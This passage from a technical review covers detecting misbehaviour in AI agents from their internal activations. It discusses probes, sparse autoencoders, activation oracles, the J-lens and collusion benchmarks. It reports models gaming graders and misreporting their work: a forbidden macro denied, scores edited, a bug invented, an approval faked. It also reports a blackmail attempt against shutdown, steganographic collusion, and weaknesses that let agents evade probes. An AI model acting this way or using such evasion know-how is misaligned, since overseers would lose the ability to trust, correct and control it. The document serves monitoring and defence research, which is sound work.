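Kramár and colleagues compared probes with language models that read the prompts, using the same test data for both. They combined the errors into one weighted figure that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe scored 2.64%, better than the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (3.71%) but worse than the larger Pro (2.21%) and Flash (2.04%). The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, because Gemini computes the activations anyway.

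The overall figure combines types of attack with very different miss rates. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with publicly known tricks, while Flash missed 8.7%. But when an attack built up over several turns of conversation, which is the closest match to an agent's trajectory, the probe missed 26.3% and Flash missed 13.5%. When another model had worked the attack into a story, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%.

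Kramár and colleagues therefore combine the two, using the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sending the remaining cases to a language model. When 8% of cases went to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty in these estimates is large. For 1,000 agents that make 50 tool calls each, that rate would mean 4,000 calls to the language model instead of 50,000. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products, which is good evidence that probes are efficient enough for live monitoring at scale.

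### Probes for deception

Other probes are meant to detect misconduct by the model itself. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, their tests included insider trading and sandbagging, deliberate underperformance of the kind that Astra's text monitor missed. Mohsin and Rahman report that such probes catch lying with few false alarms, but also flag honest text that merely discusses deception. That is a serious drawback in a software swarm, where an agent that reviews code for fraud or security holes may often write about deception. A fair test would therefore measure false alarms on security reviews as well as on ordinary chat.

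Simple probes have also detected "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to turn harmful when they encounter a trigger. This is encouraging for detecting hidden goals, but a goal that researchers install in one narrow training run may leave a clearer pattern than one a model picks up gradually.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only the property its developer chose. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of recurring patterns, called features, from activations without labels. In a common version, it calculates

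f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The list f gives the strength of each feature, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. The second step rebuilds the activation from the features as ĥ. Training minimises the difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features for each activation.

Suppose an activation is (1.2, 1.6) and three features point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can rebuild the activation with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, which total 2.8. The third can rebuild it alone with a strength of 2. The penalty on total strength therefore favours the third feature, which may stand for something more specific, such as code written for one particular input.

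To name a feature, a person or a language model looks at the passages that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. An operator could then log selected features for every agent, such as one named "special case for a known test", and raise an alarm when several subagents activate the same one at once. The name is only a hypothesis, because a feature whose strongest passages are all about hardcoded tests may respond to cheating, to any mention of tests, or to unusually short functions. An operator should check a named feature against known hacks and honest runs, as with a probe.

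### Reward hacking during generation

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, use such features to detect reward hacking. They trained two versions of each of three small open models (Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5), one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking in everyday tasks. For each of several layers, they trained an autoencoder and then a classifier that uses its features to tell the two versions apart. The monitor averages the classifier scores over all tokens and layers and reports a hack if the result is at least 0.5.

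Wilhelm and colleagues then applied the monitor to versions it had not encountered, whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The monitor's scores generally rose with the share of hacking examples. They also compared its verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which read the answers, and measured the agreement with F1, which is twice the number of correct alarms divided by the sum of all alarms and all true cases. A perfect monitor has an F1 of 1, and one that raises 169 alarms and catches 70 of 100 hacks has an F1 of 140/269, or 0.52. On the mixed versions, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

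These are good results for a method that uses only activations, but they may overstate how well it detects individual hacks. The classifier learned to tell which version of the model produced an activation, so a high score could mean that the model was trained on hacks, even if its current answer is honest. GPT-4o's verdicts could also be wrong, and F1 does not give the recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. The models in the study did not write software with tools over hours, as a swarm's agents do.

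The scores also changed as the models reasoned. Llama's were highest near the beginning and Qwen's near the end, whether the models reasoned for 64 tokens or 512. An operator who monitored only the first part of an agent's reasoning would therefore catch Llama's signal but miss much of Qwen's.

### Asking questions about activations

Probes and features return numbers, but Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in words. An investigator could give such a model a subagent's activations and ask whether the subagent believes its task is impossible.

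The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The investigator writes a question with several placeholder tokens in front of it, and the software adds one saved activation to each placeholder inside the oracle:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's own activation, v is the saved one and ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 2, the software multiplies v by 5 before adding it, so that activations from different places have a similar strength. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, which include answering questions about a hidden instruction and predicting the text before or after the saved activations. Training took 10 hours of processor time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 70 billion, on a newer processor.

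To check the oracles, Karvonen and colleagues applied them to models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One set of models gave hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed a hidden instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a method that used no activations. That method had the model continue a message that began with words such as "The secret is", as if the user were writing.

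An oracle can also appear to understand more than it does. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs nearby text from the activation and answers from that text. An operator who already has the agent's trajectory would learn nothing from such an answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on facts about invented people, then giving the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. The oracles for open models recovered the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Some of the information therefore came from the model's own knowledge.

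These accuracies are too low for the oracles to serve as an alarm. The oracles also guess when they have little evidence, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes better training conversations, activations from several layers and a stronger injection, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better basic training task. Leading questions make guessing more dangerous, since an oracle asked "Is this agent hiding something?" can produce a plausible story about concealment.

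### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that avoids leading questions because it uses no questions. One model writes a short description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, so the description has to contain useful information. The trained pairs account for 60–80% of the variation in activations.

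A good reconstruction does not prove that a description is true, because the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

The general theme of the descriptions is usually right, but individual statements are less reliable and often mention quotations or names that do not appear in the text. Statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. An investigator should therefore pay attention to a theme such as "trying to satisfy a grader" when it persists, and distrust a precise detail that appears only once.

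A stronger check is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 began a rhyme about a carrot, the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model along the difference between them. The edit produced the intended kind of rhyme about half the time, though it sometimes produced garbled lines. This is evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

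An AI agent also used these descriptions to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it did. With the descriptions, the agent could find this root cause of the model's behavior without seeing its training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help. It had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. An operator who watches only named features can therefore miss a concept if the autoencoder never learned a feature for it.

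### The J-lens and J-space

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates an activation into a ranked list of words. These are words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For layer ℓ, the method calculates

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

and then

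lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The first formula measures how a tiny change to the activation at token t would change the model's final layer at that token and at later tokens t′. E is the average over many positions and 1,000 prompts, which filters out effects that depend on one particular text. In the second formula, W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into scores for words. The functions norm and softmax rescale the numbers, as they do in the model.

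So each word has a direction inside the model. J-space is the set of activations that combine only a few of these directions. Anthropic's researchers argue that it works like a shared workspace. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. This helps show that people outside Anthropic can use the lens, but it does not test the broader theory.

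The most useful check for safety work removed particular words from J-space. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down and had a secret that the model could use for blackmail. As the model read, the lens listed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for about 30 words related to recognizing a test. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The listed words therefore affected the model's behavior, and its belief that the situation was fake had hidden a small tendency to misbehave. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

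The lens covers only concepts that one token can express, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers also warn that a well-practised form of misconduct might not pass through J-space at all. That could include reward hacks that a model has repeated thousands of times in training.

### Concealment and cheating in Claude models

Anthropic has used these tools in audits before releasing models. In one case from the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a task prohibited macros, which are short commands that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and added a line declaring that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained descriptions from the model's activations that referred to a grader and presented the false line as a way to mislead it. The model's written output mentioned neither the grader nor the aim of misleading it. An operator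 could have caught the hack by checking the code for macros, but the activations provided evidence of intent that the code alone did not.

The J-lens produced similar evidence for Opus 4.6. When the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, the list included "manipulation" and "realistic". In another run, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system and decided to invent one. The list included "panic" as the model made that decision and "fake" just before it wrote anything deceptive.

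A third case is closest to power-seeking in a swarm. The model prompted a subagent to approve its action, then presented the approval as if it came from a person. While it wrote the message, the lens listed "fake" and "fraud". Permission records should catch this too, if the platform records who issued each approval.

Suspicious words can also mislead. In one test, testers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In a case of this kind, the J-lens listed "hiding" before the tool had replied, so an alarm on that word would have gone off before the model had done anything wrong. The researchers attribute the word to the instructions, which described tool calls as private. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception only when the model gave its answer, and concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy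 but had not planned to deceive. Tracing individual features supported part of this explanation by showing that the model had already worked out an answer ending in 91 and relied on it more than on the tool.

These examples were all selected. The researchers already had reasons to look at the transcripts, and they do not report how often the same words appear during honest work. The examples show that activations can help explain suspicious behaviour, but do not provide a recall or false-alarm rate for detecting it.

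### Live alarms, audits and investigations

A live alarm has to score every token with almost no extra compute, so only probes and monitored features are suitable. The server can compute the score before the agent's tool call runs and hold the call if the score is too high. A text monitor can then read the trajectory and decide whether to release the call. Google combines a probe with Flash in this way.

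An audit before release can use slower tools because it covers a limited number of staged runs. One of the most valuable things to check is whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness of an evaluation if any description mentioned one. They found such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed it in writing. For comparison, they found it in 2 of 50 ordinary Claude Code transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

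Checking more tokens would raise the percentages, and they don't estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test. They are more useful for comparing two versions of a scenario. For example, an auditor could make a simulated swarm more realistic and check whether the agents become less aware of being tested and behave worse.

After an incident, an investigator can focus on the minutes around a decision, such as an agent's choice to join an attack. If the operator has saved the full text, including the reasoning, and kept the exact version of the model, the investigator can feed the text back through the model to recompute the activations. This is usually cheaper than storing every activation. If a model uses 8,000 two-byte numbers per token at each layer, the activations from a run of 10,000 tokens take up 160 megabytes for one layer, and those from 1,000 such runs take up 160 gigabytes.

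Reading the activations takes the most compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation. Describing every token in 1,000 runs of 10,000 tokens each would take 5 billion tokens of output, while describing 50 tokens per run would take 25 million. They consider a full reading impractical for even a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. It therefore makes sense to use probes or text monitors to choose which agents and moments to examine, and to describe only those activations.

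### Access, new models and unfamiliar work

A company that rents a model through an API cannot read its activations, so it must rely on the developer to run the probe and pass on the alarms, whereas a company that hosts an open model on its own servers can read the activations and run the probe itself. In a swarm that mixes API and self-hosted models, an operator could end up with probe scores for the subagents but none for the orchestrator.

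Each model also needs its own probe, because the same numbers mean different things in different models. An operator who uses two models has to set two thresholds and put the scores on a common scale before pooling them. These tools transfer better between versions of the same model. Karvonen and colleagues applied their oracles to retrained versions without training the oracles further, and Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor carried over to the mixed versions of each model. An operator should still repeat the test on known hacks after every update, since a probe can get worse without any sign.

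A probe's accuracy can also drop when the agents' work changes. The averaging probe that missed 99% of long attacks missed only 14% of short ones, so testing it only on short tasks would not have revealed the problem. Software swarms regularly produce unfamiliar inputs, such as new programming languages, very long logs and messages written by other agents. The operator should measure recall and false alarms separately for each kind of work, and send cases unlike the training examples to a text monitor regardless of their probe score. Tests on [colluding agents](#) also raise the possibility that a probe is responding to an instruction rather than to the agent's decision.

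A model may still learn to evade a monitor that reads its activations. Mohsin and Rahman cite a 2026 study in which a model trained to believe in its harmful goal could escape probes for hidden goals, possibly because its activations did not resemble those of a model that knows it is lying. Developers could also cause evasion by penalising models for high probe scores during training. Penalties on the chain of thought taught a model to hide its intent, and penalties on probe scores might similarly move misconduct into patterns that a probe does not detect. Developers can reduce this risk by reserving at least one probe for evaluation only.

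## Detecting collusion from the internal activity of several agents

Collusion takes at least two agents, and an operator usually doesn't know which ones to suspect. A monitor that relies on probes therefore has to combine the scores of several agents without knowing how to group them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, by Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), proposes HELIOS, a statistical framework for doing this, and NARCBench, a benchmark to test it on.

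HELIOS counts a group as colluding if its members have communicated, directly or through others, and each takes an action that the operator considers harmful. The definition leaves out intent and benefit because it is unclear whether language models have consistent preferences. It also doesn't require that the messages caused the actions. Rose and colleagues would prefer to require this, but checking it means rerunning the agents without the messages, which an operator cannot always do.

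### Testing every possible group

In HELIOS, a linear probe gives each agent a score, which is higher when the agent's activations resemble those of known colluders. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, so three agents form 4 groups and four agents form 11. For each group G, the monitor calculates a likelihood ratio:

Λ(G) = p(scores if G colludes) / p(scores if nobody colludes)

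If Λ(G) is 20, the observed scores are 20 times as likely if G colludes as they are if nobody does. The monitor then has to reduce the ratios for all the groups to one number. It can take the largest or the average:

generalised likelihood ratio = max Λ(G)

averaged likelihood ratio = Σ π(G) · Λ(G)

The weights π(G) add up to 1 and express how likely each group is to be the colluding one. An operator with no prior suspicion can give every group the same weight. If the operator also doesn't know how much collusion raises a score, the generalised ratio uses whatever amount fits the scores best.

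Suppose three agents, A, B and C, take part in a code review. Honest agents' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and colluders' scores follow the same curve with a mean of 2. An agent with score s has a likelihood ratio of e^(2s − 2), which is 7.4 for a score of 2, 2.7 for 1.5 and 0.14 for 0. If the scores are independent, the monitor multiplies the ratios of a group's members. The table shows the results for two sets of scores.

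| | A, B and C score 2, 1.5 and 0 | All three score 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Λ(A and B) | 20.1 | 7.4 |
| Λ(A and C) | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Λ(B and C) | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| Λ(A, B and C) | 2.7 | 20.1 |
| Generalised ratio | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Averaged ratio | 6.0 | 10.6 |

The two cases are equally suspicious under the generalised ratio. The averaged ratio is higher when all three agents score 1.5, because every possible group then fits the scores fairly well.

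Neither ratio is right in general. If only one group could collude and its effect on the scores were known, no test with the same false-alarm rate would catch more true cases than the likelihood ratio. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which doesn't extend to a search over many groups. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group, and they suspect that none exists, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly collusion affects their scores. If collusion produces rare but extreme scores, the monitor should use the highest one. If it raises scores slightly but constantly, adding them up works better, as it did for the 50 mildly suspicious agents in the earlier example of pooling.

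HELIOS also describes how to check a running swarm repeatedly without accumulating false alarms. After each round, the monitor calculates an evidence value that averages at most 1 when nobody colludes, and multiplies it by the values from earlier rounds. It raises an alarm when the product reaches 100. Values of 5, 4 and 6, for example, give 120. If nobody colludes, the probability that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the monitor checks. This is a stronger guarantee than a control chart offers, though the monitor takes longer to reach a decision. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this method on agents.

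### From theory to five statistics

NARCBench compares five ways of turning the agents' activations into one number per run:

- Peak Suspicion is the highest probe score.
- Deception Split is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the rest, which assumes that exactly two agents collude.
- The Asymmetry Probe is a classifier that uses the scores' average, variance and range, together with the Deception Split.
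- Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other, without using probe scores.
- Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score, joins their activations into one long list and trains a classifier on it.

Peak Suspicion and Deception Split are equivalent to generalised likelihood ratios if the scores are independent and normally distributed. Scores from copies of one model in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. The other three statistics are rules of thumb.

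### The benchmark's three parts

In NARCBench-Core, four agents discuss a case and vote on one of two options. The 50 scenarios come from 17 fields, such as medical ethics, hiring and cybersecurity. In the collusion version of each scenario, two agents receive a secret instruction to push the worse option, agree on their approach in a private channel and then join the public discussion. In the control version, all four are honest. The probe is trained on these discussions, and the benchmark's other two parts test whether it works in other settings.

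NARCBench-Transfer has six kinds of teamwork, with six scenarios each. Two involve software. One is a code review, and the other is a build pipeline in which a programmer and a tester collude to get flawed code past an honest reviewer and an honest deployer. The other four cover stock recommendations, a knowledge base, a research report and a news story.

In NARCBench-Stego, two of four blackjack players secretly work together. One tracks which cards remain and hints at this through casual table talk, and the other bets accordingly. "Stego" is short for steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text. Each pair invents its own code before the game, so a monitor cannot learn one set of signals that works for every pair.

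Rose and colleagues tested four open-weight models and trained a separate probe for each. The table gives the AUROC of the best of the five statistics in each case.

| Model | Core | Transfer, average | Code review | Build pipeline | Card game |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
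| gpt-oss-20b | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A probe trained on committee discussions could therefore detect collusion in a game where the colluders' words look like ordinary chat. But an operator would have to choose a statistic in advance, and the best one depends on the combination of task and model. On the card game with gpt-oss-20b, Activation Alignment reached 0.99 and Deception Split scored 0.40. On code review with Qwen3-32B, Deception Split reached 0.99 and Activation Alignment scored 0.39. Each software result also rests on six or fewer attempts at collusion, and only four of Qwen's attempts in the build pipeline were usable.

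Monitors that read the table talk did worse unless they were told what to look for. Without special guidance, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 games, 20 with colluders and 20 without. Given examples from Core, the material the probes were trained on, it caught 11 of the 20 colluding pairs with no false alarms. Given a description and examples of the card-counting threat, it caught all 20, again with no false alarms. Text monitoring can therefore detect hidden signals when the operator anticipates the scheme, but the operator of a software swarm often cannot do so.

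At strict thresholds, the probes performed much worse on Transfer than on the card game. With Llama, the best statistic detected 38% of collusion on Transfer at a 1% false-alarm rate. That figure is uncertain because, as Mohsin and Rahman point out, each part has at most 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm produces a rate of almost 3%.

Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight Qwen agents instead of four, the best average AUROC on Transfer fell from 0.88 to 0.64 with two colluders and to 0.74 with four. Detection on the card game stayed nearly perfect.

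### Drift from normal behaviour

A monitor can also do without examples of collusion. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, describe AcMAS, which learns only what normal agents look like. It takes each agent's activation at the last token of a response, scales it to length 1 and averages the results over many normal responses. It then measures how far a new activation h points away from this average, μ:

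δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

If μ is (1, 0) and an agent's activation is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and δ is 0.2. AcMAS flags any agent whose δ exceeds a threshold. It can then push the agent's activation back towards the average instead of removing the agent, so that the rest of the team can keep working.

AcMAS doesn't need a graph of who talks to whom, which helps when agents work at their own pace. Xu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.94 when agents take turns in rounds and 0.93 when they don't, compared with 0.72 and 0.38 for graph-based monitors. They tested groups of 8 to 80 agents. But the misbehaving agents in these tests had received harmful instructions or planted messages, so the figures measure how well AcMAS detects agents that have been attacked, not how it would respond to agents that decide to collude.

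### Agents that receive the instruction and refuse

In NARCBench, every colluder had received a secret instruction and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. To guard against this, Rose and colleagues put the instruction at the start of the context and gave all agents the same final request, but an activation reflects everything the model has read, including the instruction. They also trained a probe to tell two random halves of the honest agents apart, and it failed, as it should. This rules out some general flaws in the data but not this one, because neither half had received the instruction. Agents that received the instruction but ignored it could have shown whether the probe detects collusion or only the instruction, but the benchmark excludes them. It keeps only the 36 of 50 collusion runs in Core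 in which both colluders carried out the plan.

Mohsin and Rahman focused their test on such agents. Committees of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B discussed the Core scenarios for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 runs, the researchers instructed one or more agents to steer the vote without anyone noticing. In another 300 runs, they gave agents the same instruction but added that the agents had decided not to go along with it, and the agents then refused in the private channel. Other honest runs included agents that coordinated privately for a good purpose and agents that openly stated a preference for the worse option. The researchers always tested a probe on scenarios and wordings that were not in its training data.

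A probe trained by the NARCBench method separated colluders from refusers about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS's detector from its published description. It flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, compared with 19% of agents with no special instruction. Xu and colleagues had not released AcMAS's code, so the original might behave somewhat differently. An alarm about a harmful instruction may be useful for their stated purpose of finding agents under attack, even if the agent refuses the instruction. But treating the alarm as evidence of collusion would implicate agents that had refused to collude.

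A probe trained with refusers among the honest examples separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00 and caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The AUROC fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman ran the same replies through the model again without the instruction or the private messages. The probe had apparently relied on the instruction and on the sentence about refusing, and could detect little in the agents' own words.

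The drop was smaller in other settings, where the AUROC without the instruction was 0.75 on code review, 0.77 with a larger Qwen model and 0.80 with a Mistral model. Part of the drop could also come from giving the probe unfamiliar input. But the probe seems to respond to the instruction even when agents never act on it. It flagged 59% of runs in which colluders made no private deal and did not vote for the target, compared with 90% when they acted and 5% for refusers.

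### Results that leak from the vote

A collusion run counted as successful if every colluder voted for the target option, so any monitor that scores a run after the vote has access to the answer. Mohsin and Rahman wrote a rule that flags a run if anyone voted for the target. It reached an AUROC of 0.990 without using a model, but it detected nothing before the vote. The AUROC of language models that read the discussion was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

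The fix is to score each run before the vote and to count failed attempts as well as successful ones, because an operator would also want to know about the 588 of 1,000 attempts that failed. The equivalent mistake in a coding swarm would be to test a monitor on logs that already show which flawed changes the reviewers merged.

### Collusion that never reaches the public discussion

Comparison with monitors that read text can mislead by making probes look especially good. In 57% of the committee attempts, a slightly higher share than on code review, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so text monitors had little to find.

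Mohsin and Rahman estimated how well a reader of the discussion could detect collusion. Another model labelled which option each message supported, and its labels matched the majority of three people on 97% of a sample of 60 messages. A classifier then used every agent's position in every round. It caught 5% of the attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 86% for the probe trained with refusers. Most of that difference comes from the probe's access to the secret instruction, which never appeared in the public discussion.

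The classifier caught 36% of attempts on code review. Public discussion of code thus seems to contain more evidence of collusion than the committee discussions do, perhaps because somebody has to argue for merging a flawed change. Tone and evasiveness could provide clues that a count of positions leaves out.

### Signs of the decision itself

To separate the decision to collude from the instruction, Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but told them the choice was theirs. They trained a probe to distinguish the agents that joined from those that refused. Both groups had received the same prompt, so this "decision probe" could not learn to detect the instruction. The table compares the decision probe with the probe trained on instructed colluders and refusers.

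| Test | Probe trained with refusers | Decision probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Colluders or refusers (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents free to choose: joined or refused (AUROC) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Attempts caught before the vote, at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The 0.73 result is good evidence that activations contain some information about what an agent has decided, but the signal is weak. Adding several kinds of honest agents to the decision probe's training raised its recall from 19% to 45%, though the researchers describe these improved versions as exploratory. Adding more agents that had joined the collusion did not help. The probe's worst false alarms were on honest agents that coordinated in private, so it seems to detect private agreement more than bad intent.

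If 10 of 1,000 groups in a swarm colluded, these errors would make about two-thirds of the alarms false. That could still be acceptable if each alarm only led to a closer look.

### Goals trained into the weights

An agent may also have a harmful goal that no prompt mentions. Mohsin and Rahman created such agents by training one copy of the model on the replies of colluders, with the secret instruction removed, and trained another copy on the replies of honest coordinators for comparison. All agents then received the same honest prompt in ten new scenarios. In a pilot, the agents trained on colluders' replies voted for the target 96% of the time, while those trained on honest replies never did.

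The probe trained with refusers separated the two kinds of agents with an AUROC of 0.995, although its training data included no agents with a goal in their weights. The decision probe reached 0.93. The probe trained with refusers still reached 0.99 on only the messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target. The probes therefore detect more than the presence of an instruction.

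Thresholds did not transfer as well as the rankings. At the threshold set on instructed agents, the probe trained with refusers flagged every run with the harmful goal, but also 21% of runs with the honestly trained copy and 28% with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but flagged only 14% of the harmful runs. Training on colluders' replies may also leave traces of their style, which a probe could detect instead of the goal. The honestly trained copy controls for extra training but not for these traces.

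Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the probes mostly detect a collusive goal that the agent holds and has not refused, and, to a lesser extent, the decision to act on it. Their experiment with changing the activations fits this view. When they erased the probe's direction while colluders wrote, the success rate of collusion fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction did not lower it, and adding the probe's direction to refusers did not make them collude. The model evidently uses something along this direction, but that alone is not enough to cause collusion.

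### Collusion that nobody requested

The probes did worst on agents that start colluding by themselves, which is the most relevant case for a software swarm. Rose and colleagues recreated a setting from the study by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which pairs of agents approve or reject each other's work. A fault in the setting kept the agents from sending each other enough text to check the work properly, but at least one agent still approved it in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five statistics were no better than chance at detecting these rounds, and the best, Sorted Concatenation, reached 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman tried their own probe on the original study's published records, and its AUROC was 0.50.

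The two groups of researchers disagree about how visible such collusion is. In the records that Mohsin and Rahman used, agents colluded so openly that counting words was enough to detect most of it. But when Rose and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read the reasons and reflections of the agents in their own runs, it found stated collusion in only 2 of the 229 rounds. The difference may be due to the runs coming from different experiments. Rose and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents may have judged badly rather than colluded. An agent can carelessly approve work it cannot check without having made a deal, so a probe that detects no collusion may be right.

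They also built a simplified version of the July message board, where agents could find a request for help and post a solution. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution. The best statistic reached an AUROC of 0.74, but four positive cases are too few to support any conclusion. The probe also came from a different model, whose activations the researchers had to shorten to make them fit.

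### Scanning a live discussion

Deception Split assumes two colluders, while a real group could have any number. Mohsin and Rahman therefore adapted the scan statistic, a method that epidemiologists use to find clusters of disease on a map. For every possible group of suspects C, it compares the average score inside the group with the average outside:

S(C) = (average in C − average outside C) / √(1/size of C + 1/number outside C)

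The group with the highest S(C) becomes the list of suspects. For any given size, the best group consists of the highest-scoring agents, so the monitor only has to sort the agents by score and try each cut-off. For 1,200 agents, that means checking 1,199 groups instead of 2¹²⁰⁰.

With the earlier scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, S is 1.02 for agent A alone and 1.43 for A and B together, so the scan flags A and B. When all three agents score 1.5, S is zero for every group because no agent stands out, so the scan can miss a swarm in which every agent colludes. A second version avoids this by comparing each agent's score with a fixed model of honest scores instead of with the other agents' scores.

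The scan identified the exact set of colluders before the vote without being given their number. An alarm based on the highest score caught more attempts than the scan did, 86% compared with 76%. During the discussion, an alarm based on the highest score in the latest round caught 93% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, usually in the same round the instruction arrived. Both results used the probe trained with refusers, so they mostly show that the probe quickly detects which agents have received an instruction.

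The false-alarm rate matched its target only when the researchers set the threshold on honest runs with unfamiliar wording. When they moved a monitor between committees and code review, its ranking of runs remained excellent, but a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% or 4%. An operator can correct this by resetting the threshold on ordinary honest runs from the new task, without examples of collusion.

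### Controls for testing a collusion monitor

Mohsin and Rahman combine their checks into a protocol that applies to text monitors as well as activation monitors. An operator could adapt it to a coding swarm as follows.

| Control | Possible use in a coding swarm |
|---|---|
| Score every attempt before the outcome | Stop the log before the merge decision and include attempts that reviewers blocked |
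| Include agents that refuse | Add reviewers that receive a request to approve bad code and turn it down |
| Remove the instruction and score again | Delete the request from the context and keep the agent's own review |
| Compare different choices under one prompt | Let reviewers decide whether to help, then compare those that do with those that don't |
| Try a baseline without the model | Check whether message length or speaking order gives the same result |
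| Measure the best possible reader of the public record | Find out how many attempts leave any sign in the review thread |
| Test a goal that no prompt mentions | Include agents that acquired the goal in training |
| Report recall at 1% and 0.1% false alarms | Collect thousands of honest runs, since 1% of 36 runs is less than one |
| Recalibrate on new wordings and tasks | Reset the threshold when the project or the orchestrator's prompts change |

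A baseline classifier that didn't use the model, only message length, speaking position, the number of messages and committee size, separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was only 0.54. A probe that scores 0.9 against ordinary agents is therefore only slightly better than this baseline.

### Agents that know about the monitor

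In *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations*, Das, Ponde and colleagues (2026) warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. Mohsin and Rahman report that the probe then detected fewer of these agents at a fixed threshold, although its AUROC barely changed. They found a similar effect in their own study, where recall dropped from 87% to 71% when they told agents about the monitor, and to 55% when they also told colluders to avoid detection. Scores fell for nearly all agents, so resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Neither study tested agents that had learned through training to evade a probe, which could be harder to detect.

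### From committees to coding swarms

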